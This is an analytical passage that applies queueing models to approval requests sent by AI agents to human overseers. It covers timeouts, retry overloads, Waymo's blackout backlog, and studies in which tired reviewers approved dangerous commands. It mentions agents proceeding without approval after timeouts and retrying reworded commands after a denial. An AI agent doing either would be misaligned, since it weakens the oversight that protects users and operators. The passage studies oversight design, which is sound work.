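Hassin and Haviv describe a model by Holt and Sherman with a similar race over arrival times. A fixed number of prizes goes to the first people in line at a set hour. People arrive early to get ahead of one another, and those who value the prize most relative to their time come first. Letting latecomers see they are too late and go home leaves the average wait unchanged, because the winners then come even earlier.

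Some evidence suggests that people wait longer when they expect a longer queue. *Adaptive Behavior of Impatient Customers in Tele-Queues* (Zohar, Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2002) examines a year of calls to a bank. Among customers who phoned for technical help with the bank's internet service, the average wait ranged from about 100 seconds at some times of day to 240 at others, yet the share who hung up stayed near 38%. If their patience were fixed, more of them should have hung up when waits were longer, as new customers did. Zohar and colleagues conclude that experienced callers adapt their patience to the wait they expect.

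This fits the race, but it doesn't show that callers were competing. They may have learned how long a wait to expect, and people who call late in the evening may already be more patient. Zohar and colleagues also show that if patience grows faster than the expected wait, the same queue can settle at several different average waits. Two teams with identical agents and overseers could then have very different delays, depending on the waits their agents had come to expect.

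### Waste without collapse

The best reply to the fourth view is that crowding does not make the queue grow without limit. Agents that know the true wait stop asking when the delay would outweigh the value of the reply, so the overseer always has some spare time. In the example, self-interested agents keep the overseer busy 80% of the time, even if hundreds more requests come up every hour and go unsent. Naor's queue is stable for the same reason, and timeouts would keep a queue bounded even if agents asked every time. The models therefore predict that long waits will cancel the value of asking, but not that the system will collapse.

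The reply depends on agents knowing the true wait, which timeouts make harder to learn. As Zohar and colleagues note, someone who gives up learns only that the wait was longer than their patience. In the example with 40 requests an hour and five-minute timeouts, an agent that averaged only its successful requests would estimate 2.4 minutes in line, while a request that never expired would have waited 3.9 minutes on average. The agent would therefore ask too often. But when Zohar and colleagues simulated callers who learned from experience, the queue settled where their theory predicted.

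The models also assume a large number of customers, each too small to affect its own later waits. When an overseer has only ten agents, some of the delay an agent causes falls on its own next requests. Hassin and Haviv give a formula for queues in which each decision-maker controls a stream of customers. The results below come from applying that formula to the example, where every agent chooses how often to ask and counts the delay to its own requests.

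| Independent decision-makers | Requests per hour | Mean reply time | Combined gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 4.5 minutes | $92 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 5.4 minutes | $87 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 6.8 minutes | $68 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 7.8 minutes | $50 |
| Very many | 24 | 10 minutes | $0 |

Ten far-sighted agents would keep over half of the possible gain. Two programs that each manage half the agents would lose only about 5% of that gain, which supports coordination even when no single program controls every agent.

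A deeper objection is that AI agents need not be selfish in the way customers are. The robot in the off-switch game has the same goal as its human. If several such agents work for the same engineer, each would consider how its request might delay the others' tasks before asking. The conflict then arises only if developers train or instruct each agent to pursue only its own task. Even agents with shared goals need to know how busy the overseer is. Goodrich and colleagues likewise expect their robots to act short-sightedly unless the robots can estimate the person's workload.

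Agents can also ask too rarely, even in a crowded queue. The calculation uses $10 as the value of a reply both to the agent and to everyone affected. If a review also prevents harm that the agent ignores, the true value is higher, and so is the best number of requests. At a true value of $50, the best number is the 24 an hour that agents send when each values a reply at $10. Above $50, agents ask too rarely, and a charge would make the problem worse. Naor allows for cases in which the right policy is to subsidize joining the queue.

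The delay figures may also leave out some costs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine requests use up the limited attention a reviewer needs to catch a dangerous action. If so, a routine request should be charged more than $5.50, while a request that might prevent serious harm should cost less or nothing.

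## What happens to a request after its agent stops waiting?

Timeouts keep a queue short only if expired requests leave it, which is an assumption of the third view. On the fourth view, an agent gains little by withdrawing a request it no longer needs, because a stale request mostly delays other agents. In practice, the outcome depends on the software that runs the agents, which can withdraw an expired request, leave it in the queue, or let the agent send it again.

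### Answers that no agent is waiting for

In the earlier example, twelve agents send 40 requests an hour to an engineer who can review 30, and each agent stops waiting for an answer after ten minutes. If expired requests leave the queue, the engineer gives about 29 useful answers an hour.

If expired requests stay in the queue and the engineer takes them in order of arrival, the queue grows by about ten an hour. After half an hour, five requests are in line, which is ten minutes' work, so requests sent from then on expire before the engineer reaches them. From about the fortieth minute, every answer goes to an agent that has already moved on. By the end of a day without breaks, the engineer is answering requests that are two hours old, and another 80 are still in line. Only about two dozen of the roughly 240 reviews reach an agent in time.

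Stale requests also remove the limit that a finite-source queue normally places on the number of open requests. In the earlier example, 20 agents stopped whenever they asked, so there were never more than 20 open requests. Replies took 22 minutes, but each one was useful. With five-minute timeouts and no withdrawal, one agent can have several old requests in line at once. The agents send about 50 requests an hour, and the queue grows by 20 an hour. About 16 agents are at work at any moment instead of nine, but within about a quarter of an hour, answers stop arriving in time to be useful.

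Telephone engineers have known for decades that an overloaded system can waste time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Doshi and Heffes (1986), in *Overload Performance of Several Processor Queueing Disciplines for the M/M/1 Queue*, describe exchanges so busy that the dial tone comes late. Some callers start dialling before they hear it, so the exchange misses digits and the call fails after the exchange has spent time on it. Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, describes the same problem in data centres. A server completes requests as fast as ever, but the programs that sent them have timed out, so its "goodput", the rate of useful work, is zero.

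A late answer to an approval request can still be useful, unlike a late answer to a phone call. If the agent went ahead without approval, a review two hours later may catch a bad deletion while a backup still exists. The overseer can also skip a stale request if the software labels it. If the engineer could dismiss each one in 12 seconds, they would have time for about 29 useful reviews an hour, as many as if stale requests were withdrawn. The fall to zero useful reviews therefore depends on the engineer being unable to tell which requests are stale.

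### When agents ask again

An agent that gets no reply may reasonably suspect that its request was lost and send it again. Suppose agents make 24 new requests an hour, and the engineer's mean reply time is ten minutes. Each agent waits an hour for a reply before resending and sends a request at most three times, and the old copies stay in the queue. On a normal day, only about one request in 500 waits that long, so the retries add almost nothing to the engineer's work.

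They still add little after a half-hour meeting. About 16 requests are waiting when the engineer returns, a new request waits about half an hour, and the queue usually clears over the next two hours or so.

A two-hour absence causes an overload that continues after the engineer returns. Agents begin to repeat their requests after the first hour, and by the end of the second more than 70 are in line. The engineer would need over two hours to review them, so new requests expire too. The agents have no more questions than before, but once they send every request three times, the engineer receives 72 requests an hour and can review only 30, so the queue grows by 42 an hour. A second engineer could not end the overload, because two can review only 60 requests an hour.

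The same agents and engineer can thus settle into either of two states. In one, replies take ten minutes. In the other, replies never arrive in time, and the overload continues until the agents stop work or someone intervenes.

With a ten-minute timeout, the queue would overload even without a disturbance. On a normal day, nearly 30% of requests would wait longer than ten minutes, and repeat requests would raise demand to about 33 an hour, already more than the engineer can review.

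Agents that stop work while they wait are less exposed to overload, because an agent repeating one request sends no others. Seven such agents with one-hour timeouts would send only about six requests an hour, even if every request expired. Short timeouts weaken this protection. Ten such agents with ten-minute timeouts would send about 37 requests an hour, enough to keep an overload going.

### Outages that outlast their cause

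Bronson and colleagues (2021) named such breakdowns in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, drawing on a decade of running very large computer systems. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, and continues after the trigger has gone because a feedback loop sustains it. In the retry example, the engineer's absence is the trigger and the repeated requests are the loop. Bronson and colleagues treat the loop as the root cause, since many triggers can set it off. They also note that the loop often comes from a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

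In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 outages that fit the pattern, at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of these outages, far more than any other mechanism. In December 2021, a planned expansion overloaded a network at Amazon, connections timed out, and the retries added load that caused more timeouts. The outage lasted over nine hours. Engineers ended more than half of the 21 outages at least partly by throttling or dropping requests.

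A feedback loop can form even without repeated requests. During a Spotify outage, the software wrote extra log entries for each request that timed out, so failed requests took more work than successful ones. An approval tool that notifies the overseer whenever a request expires could have a similar effect.

Huang and colleagues also give a condition under which a system is certain to recover:

normal load < capacity / largest possible amplification.

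Amplification is how many times the loop can multiply the work. With up to three copies of each request, the engineer's limit is 30/3 = 10 requests an hour, or about three agents. Below that limit, demand stays within capacity even if every request is sent three times. Above it, the system is "vulnerable", meaning it runs normally until a large enough trigger occurs. At 24 requests an hour, a single retry of each request would raise demand to 48, which exceeds the capacity of 30. With unlimited retries, no load is completely safe, but a low load can still help a system recover. In one of the outages, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity suffered a severe trigger and heavy amplification, yet recovered by itself once the trigger had gone.

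The share of outages that retries sustained is weak evidence of how often retries cause trouble in general. Huang and colleagues could study only failures severe enough for a public report, and they had to use their judgement where a report left out details. All the outages also involved computers serving other computers, whereas a human overseer can notice that the same question has come up three times and delete the copies. A permanent breakdown is therefore less likely in an approval queue than in a data centre, provided the copies look alike and the overseer can see the whole queue.

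Retries are tempting because they help every day and do harm only rarely. Brooker points out that adding retries will lower a team's daily error rate but can also turn a short outage into a long one. A developer who measures how many approval requests get an answer would see the same improvement after adding retries.

### Four remedies and their costs

With 40 requests an hour, ten-minute timeouts and no retries, standard queueing formulas give the following results once the queue reaches a steady state.

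| Rule | Reviews per hour | Answers in time, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival, nothing removed | 30 | 0 |
| In order of arrival, expired requests removed | 29 | 29 |
| Newest first, nothing removed | 30 | 26 |
| At most four open requests, nothing removed | 27 | 25 |

Removing expired requests works best here, but it requires tracking when each agent stops waiting. The overseer also can't see which steps nobody checked unless the software lists them separately. Because removal shortens the wait, it gives agents a reason to ask more often.

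Limiting retries means more requests are lost when messages fail to arrive. Spacing retries further apart still lets agents ask again, but for agents that carry on working it only postpones the extra load, since each request may still go out three times. The delay helps if the queue can drain before the repeats arrive. Huang and colleagues observe that it also gives engineers time to fix the trigger. For agents that stop and wait, spacing reduces the load directly.

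An easier fix is to make each repeat replace the earlier copy and take over its place in line. The agent can then repeat a request any number of times, and the overseer still has only one copy to review. If each repeat went to the back of the line instead, requests from an agent with a short timeout might never reach the front.

**Serving the newest request first** works because its agent is probably still waiting. Doshi and Heffes compared this rule with serving requests in order of arrival, combining each with ways of discarding old requests, and found that the choice greatly affected how many calls an overloaded telephone exchange completed. A Bell Labs study, *Overload control in star networks* (1988), compared newest-first service with throttling requests at their source. Serving the newest first produced more useful work when requests arrived at three to four times the rate the system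 could handle, even though the throttle was always at its best setting.

Newest-first service makes older requests wait longer. In the example with 24 requests an hour, about 3% would wait more than an hour, compared with 0.2% if requests were handled in order of arrival. An agent could also return to the front of the queue by cancelling its request and sending it again, which would reward the behaviour that causes retry overloads.

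Maurer writes in *Fail at Scale* that Facebook's services therefore took requests in order until a queue began to form, then served the newest first. A request could wait up to 100 milliseconds if the queue had been empty at some point in the last 100 milliseconds, but only 5 milliseconds otherwise. Requests in a brief burst could thus wait their turn, but when a queue persisted, the services quickly dropped the excess. Maurer reports that the same two settings worked for a wide range of services, whereas fixed timeouts and length limits needed separate tuning for each. Human reviews vary much more in duration than server requests, so an approval queue might need more tuning.

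**Refusing a request on arrival** lets the agent take its fallback action immediately instead of waiting for an answer it won't get. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Its clients timed out after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge of 15 requests a second, the server recovered if its queue had room for 35 requests but not if it had room for 150. When they reproduced the failure on Amazon's infrastructure, the results were broadly similar, though with more retries than the simulation predicted.

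The timeout explains the difference. Clients wait five seconds, but a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request that gets into it is likely to be answered in time to be useful. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who takes two minutes per review and has one-hour timeouts should have fewer than 30 open requests. The best limit in the table is four because the timeout is only ten minutes and some reviews run long.

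When the queue is full, a length limit rejects the next request, however important it is. Four questions about variable names could keep out one about deleting a database table. The software could reserve a place for urgent requests, but it would first have to recognise them. At Facebook, each client also stopped sending requests to a service once it had too many outstanding. A similar limit on each agent would stop any single agent from filling the queue.

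Once an overload has taken hold, the quickest remedy is to empty the queue. But the agents must be notified that their requests are gone. In the retry example, agents that weren't notified would resend most of their requests within the hour, and the queue would soon be too long for any agent to get an answer in time.

### Defaults in current agent software

Current agent software handles unanswered approval requests mainly by waiting or by refusing them. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, an approval request can stay open indefinitely while the agent is paused. If the person may take longer to answer than the program can reasonably keep running, Anthropic advises developers to save the session, let the program exit and resume later. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, also saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely.

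A request that never expires can still become out of date, because the facts behind it can change while its agent waits. LangChain warns developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the agent acts on the approval. An engineer who approves the deletion of a database table on Monday may not know that another program began using it on Sunday.

In OpenClaw, an agent program that people can control through chat apps, a request to run a command expires after 30 minutes by default and counts as a denial, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. The agent then receives notice that the command did not run. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows a similar design. The agent can wait for hours, days or indefinitely, and it cancels the action if the person rejects it or the time runs out.

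Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lets the developer set the time limit. Its example allows seven days to approve an expense, sends a reminder after four hours, and passes the request to a manager after 24. The sample code removes a request from the list of pending approvals when someone approves or rejects it, but has no step to remove it when the time runs out. A developer who copied the code without adding that step could leave people looking at expired requests.

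These defaults avoid the worst retry loops because none of them sends new copies of an unanswered request every few minutes. Letta, another agent platform, can resend approval requests when a new session begins, but these requests are still unanswered. LangChain advises that if an approval is still pending in an outside system, the agent should pause again instead of submitting a new job, which is close to the replacement rule.

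The agent itself may still retry. A language model told that its command did not run may try a slightly different one, which creates a new request. The queue cannot easily identify this as a repeat, so a cap on retries would not count it and the overseer would have to read it from the beginning. A time limit that treats silence as denial therefore helps keep the queue from filling up only if the agent accepts the denial.

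### Errors that come back as work

A request can also return after the overseer has answered it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews work drafted by AI. Some errors pass review, cause trouble later and come back to the same people for correction. Each task therefore takes up more of the team's time than the review alone:

attention per task = r + p(r) × R,

where r is the review time, p(r) is the chance that an error gets through after a review of that length, and R is the average time needed to correct it. Longer reviews let fewer errors through, but with diminishing returns, and some errors escape however long the review. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if this total is less than the time needed to do the task by hand, and if the team hands over enough of its tasks.

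Suppose the engineer in the running example misses a problem in 5% of reviews, and each missed problem takes the engineer 20 minutes to repair. A review still takes two minutes, but the average request now takes 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 minutes. The engineer can therefore handle only 20 requests an hour, fewer than the 24 that had seemed sustainable.

Rework also lengthens waits because it is irregular. Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with hypothetical numbers, not measurements from a real team. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks return and need over two hours more on average. AI cuts the mean time per task from 60 minutes to 51. Yet if a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because one long correction delays every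 task behind it. The time saved outweighs the irregularity only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours.

The loop can feed itself, because a crowded reviewer has good reason to check less. In the model, a reviewer should look at a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

cost of the reviewer's time / (effectiveness of review × loss from an escaped error).

The value placed on the reviewer's time accounts for the delay to everyone in line, so it rises as the queue grows. More drafts then pass without a check, which saves time immediately but sends more errors back later. For some workloads, the equations may have more than one solution, and Bartolucci and Vivo use the one in which the value of the reviewer's time is lowest. They do not examine whether a team could get stuck in a solution with a longer queue, as it can with retries.

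The same arithmetic limits how much timeouts can help when agents go ahead without approval after a request expires. In the earlier example, 40 requests arrive each hour, each review takes two minutes, and expired requests leave the queue. If one action in ten is harmful, the engineer must also repair the damage before reviewing anything else. With ten-minute repairs, an expired request takes one minute of the engineer's time on average. The engineer then has time for only about 20 reviews an hour, and the other 20 requests expire. With 20-minute repairs, an expired request takes as much time as a review, so the 40 requests need 80 minutes of the engineer's attention every hour, however many expire.

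## Do requests arrive independently or all at once?

Agents often depend on the same server, password or supplier. When something they share breaks, they may all stop within a minute and ask the same question. The queue formulas so far don't account for this, because they assume that agents send requests independently, so that a question from one agent doesn't make a question from another more likely.

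Suppose the ten agents in the running example use one test server, which fails at 10:00. All ten ask the engineer whether to switch to the backup. If each review takes exactly two minutes, the first reply arrives at 10:02 and the last at 10:20. The agents wait an average of 11 minutes for a reply, compared with 6 when they ask independently.

If every agent has the same five-minute timeout and the engineer starts reviews at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:04, the other seven agents stop waiting at 10:05 and take the fallback action. If the fallback is to go ahead, all seven start using the backup at once without approval.

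Identical timeouts also keep the agents bunched together, because they undo the spacing that the first wait creates. Without timeouts, an agent that gets its reply at 10:02 and works for exactly 18 minutes asks again at 10:20, just as the engineer finishes the tenth review. The next agent asks at 10:22, and no agent has to queue. If the agents share a timeout, the engineer has nothing to review between 10:06 and 10:20, and then seven agents ask together at 10:23. Real working times vary, so both patterns would blur after a few rounds.

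### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis faced this problem on a large scale when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but its software sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. The assistant answers the question but doesn't drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days after the blackout, describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and a backlog formed.

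Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. In the first hours, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

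Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of stalled cars, which they put at more than 1,500. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so the backlog caused fewer than 1,593 stops, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

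The filing describes cars that wait until an assistant responds and mentions no time limit. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck that gets no reply from its assistants would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Such a timeout helps only if the vehicle can reach a safe place. A car boxed in at a junction may have no better option than staying put.

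Cars that block one another make the queue harder to manage. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, notes that some of the robotaxis were in each other's way and that assistants might have to free certain cars first. Answering the second car in a blocked lane achieves nothing until the first one moves. Smith, who had no inside knowledge of Waymo's queue, also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of assistants would explain.

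### What the city recorded

San Francisco's transport agency and its fire, police and emergency departments described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

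In the most serious delay, dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and it met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5:28 to ask the company to remove the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also hindered two fire responses. During one, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first warned driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

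The hotline was a second queue, and the same event overloaded it. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for over two and a half hours in total, and one call took 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Some were repeat calls about a car that hadn't moved, much like the retries agents send when nobody answers.

The surge in requests that Waymo gives as its explanation started at 5 pm, too late to have caused the first incidents in the city's records. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the emergency department, told a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic at the burning substation at 2:20 pm, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm. The surge may have caused most of the later incidents, but the city's filing gives no reason why the car in front of the ambulance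 had stopped.

Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension turned away new passengers but did not clear the cars already on the streets, which still had to cross dark junctions on their way back. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors that the company had not paused sooner because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

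The city also warns that its staff keep records to run emergency services, and that harm from the cars is hard to separate from harm from the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. The clock times for the ambulance and the hotline calls are therefore stronger evidence than the sevenfold rise in reported incidents.

### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

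Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Waymo's letter to the senator explains how so few assistants can be enough. Each one answers a request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a common pool instead of watching particular cars. Waymo sets staffing by the number of requests it expects in each city at each time of day, and the car usually resolves its question before anyone replies.

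Whether 70 is generous depends on how often cars ask for help, which Waymo does not disclose. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. The following numbers are therefore invented, except for the staff and fleet sizes.

Suppose each of the 3,000 cars needs an answer once an hour, and each answer takes an assistant half a minute. About 50 requests then arrive each minute, and 70 assistants can handle 140. If the cars ask independently, one may meet a blocked road while thousands of others don't, so the variations largely cancel out and the number of requests stays between about 36 and 64 in roughly 19 minutes out of 20. The assistants are busy about a third of the time, and a car rarely has to queue.

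Then the traffic lights go out in one city, and each of the 800 cars there needs an answer every five minutes. Those cars send 160 requests a minute and the other 2,200 send about 37, for a total of 197, far more than the assistants can handle. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the mean reply time settles at just over two and a half minutes, five times as long as it takes to answer a request. If all the requests share one line, cars in cities with working lights wait just as long.

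The ratio of cars to assistants is the same in both cases. Independent requests even out in a larger fleet, so a company can safely give each assistant more cars as it grows. This doesn't help in a blackout, because every car in the area has the same problem at once. Staffing for the evening of the blackout in this example would take nearly 100 assistants, about 30 of whom would be needed only in an emergency.

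The real surge may have been even steeper, because a car that normally resolves its own request before an assistant responds might be unable to do so at a traffic light that is out. More requests would then arrive, and a larger share of them would need a person to answer them.

Supervisor Myrna Melgar made the same distinction after the hearing, calling Waymo's support adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants to match. That works if extra people can start within minutes, but Cooper could not say how many Waymo had added for surges. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, notes that the company also would not say when it would be able to respond faster.

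A 2024 California law required driverless-car companies to let first responders reach a human operator by hotline within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. Because the law limits the wait itself, a company can't comply just by having enough operators per car on an average day.

### Timeouts that end at different moments

In the running example, the ten agents could choose their timeouts at random between zero and ten minutes, so that the average is still five. Some agents would give up almost at once, but others would still be waiting when the engineer becomes free at 10:06 and 10:08. On average, the engineer would review four or five of the ten requests instead of three. The agents that give up would do so at different times, which would also spread out their next requests.

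Zeltyn found that identical timeouts lose the fewest requests when requests arrive independently, but this result reverses when they arrive in a burst. If every request in the burst times out after five minutes, the engineer has a full queue until then and an empty one afterward. A designer who expects both arrival patterns might vary the timeouts only slightly, enough to stop agents from returning together.

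With random timeouts, more than half the requests still go unanswered, and chance determines which ones. Timeouts would have helped little at junctions where the traffic lights were out, because the cars there needed permission to move and had nowhere better to wait.

### One answer to ten identical questions

The engineer can save far more time by noticing that all ten agents' requests concern the same server and answering them with one two-minute review.

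| Rule when ten agents ask at once | Requests answered | Mean reply time for those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reviews, no timeout | 10 | 11 minutes |
| Separate reviews, identical 5-minute timeouts | 3 | 4 minutes |
| Separate reviews, random timeouts of 0 to 10 minutes | 4.5 on average | 5.5 minutes |
| One shared review, no timeout | 10 | 2 minutes |

Even if the engineer spent an extra three minutes checking that the requests were the same, every agent would have its answer in five minutes. The software has to put the requests side by side first, which could be hard because agents may word the same question in ten different ways.

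A shared answer also concentrates mistakes. If the engineer misses a problem in 5% of reviews and each miss is independent, ten separate reviews have a 40% chance of at least one error but rarely produce more than two. A single shared review has a 5% chance of an error, which would affect all ten agents. The average number of agents that get a wrong answer is the same. In practice, separate reviews protect less than this suggests, because an engineer who misjudges the backup server once will probably misjudge it nine more times.

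The larger danger is that requests that look alike can need different answers. Fortune (2025) quotes a San Francisco resident who saw five Waymos crowding the traffic light outside his apartment. One answer about that light could have served all five, but "treat it as a four-way stop" would have been wrong at the junctions where police were directing traffic by hand that evening.

### What Waymo changed

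Waymo responded by adding a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. This gives its cars more context at dark signals and reduces the number of requests they send, though its filing gives no figure for the reduction. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Because people now make the decision for a region rather than a single junction, a car that would once have sent a request about an unusual junction may now cross it without a human check.

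Two later incidents disrupted multiple Waymos at once, but had other causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams on streets flooded by a storm on 18 November, and that Waymo paused its service. We can't learn much about the blackout fix from either incident, because knowing the power is out doesn't help a car judge deep water or a jammed road.

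Waymo prepared differently for the storm. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports the company's statement that it had tracked the weather and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at around 11 am. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can ask for help at once, however well their software handles floods. Waymo could reduce its fleet in advance because storms are forecast, unlike substation fires.

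## Does a busy reviewer still catch bad actions?

A queue also gets shorter when the person answering requests stops reading them. Suppose the engineer with ten agents approves each request after a 12-second glance instead of a two-minute review. By the finite-source formula, the mean reply time falls from 6 minutes to 13 seconds, and the average number of agents at work rises from 7.5 to 9.9. Every measure of waiting improves, though the engineer now checks almost nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

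A heavy workload could weaken reviews in two ways. A reviewer who has already answered many requests may get tired or start approving out of habit, and one with many requests still waiting may hurry. The best evidence so far concerns the first effect.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor had hired for what they thought was a coding study. The testers answered Claude Code's permission prompts as they worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

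Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The table shows how their decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

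Adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, about 5% of those auto mode missed. The testers' overall catch rate was much higher.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The study varied how many prompts a person had already answered, but not how many were waiting. An overseer can answer 50 prompts without ever having a long queue. In the running example, three agents that keep working while they wait send the engineer 50 requests in five hours, though replies take only 3 minutes on average. Ten agents that stop working when they ask send 50 requests in about two hours.

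The decline is also less certain than the overall result. Anthropic does not report how many testers got past 50 prompts, and those who did may have been clicking quickly from the start. It also does not report whether the experimenters timed the swap at random. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure.

### How far the result carries over

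The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and they might reasonably have assumed that nobody would let a study do real damage. That probably made them less careful than engineers at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study also counted only the dangerous actions they missed, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

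Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. The software developer Simon Willison commented the next day that he fully believed people tire of confirming actions, but he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

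Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. But users often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users bypass the queue by starting with permission checks switched off.

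Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one engineer who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed better than the software.

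*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. 64% of the developers said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who give their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at approval requests, so the requests may get the least scrutiny where people delegate the most. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they can't show whether autonomy causes the inattention.

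Tiredness is only one reason why reviews fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information even for a well-rested reviewer, for instance because it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A company therefore can't tell from a reviewer's activity or confidence whether the review worked.

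### What a weak review is worth

For the agent with the database table, asking is worth 5 units if the overseer blocks every harmful deletion, but only 0.68 if the overseer blocks 13.6% of them. Each minute of delay subtracts half a unit, so in the second case the agent should wait no more than about 80 seconds, less time than a proper review takes.

When a reviewer misses most bad actions, approvals can let through more harm than timeouts do. In the earlier example with 20 agents and five-minute timeouts, two harmful deletions an hour went ahead because their requests had expired. The engineer's 30 reviews an hour include three more requests for harmful deletions, and an engineer who catches 13.6% of them would approve about 2.6 an hour. A record of expired requests would not include those approvals.

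### A reviewer who tires

If each request wears the reviewer down, sending more requests can make a system less safe. Emre Turan models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity)).

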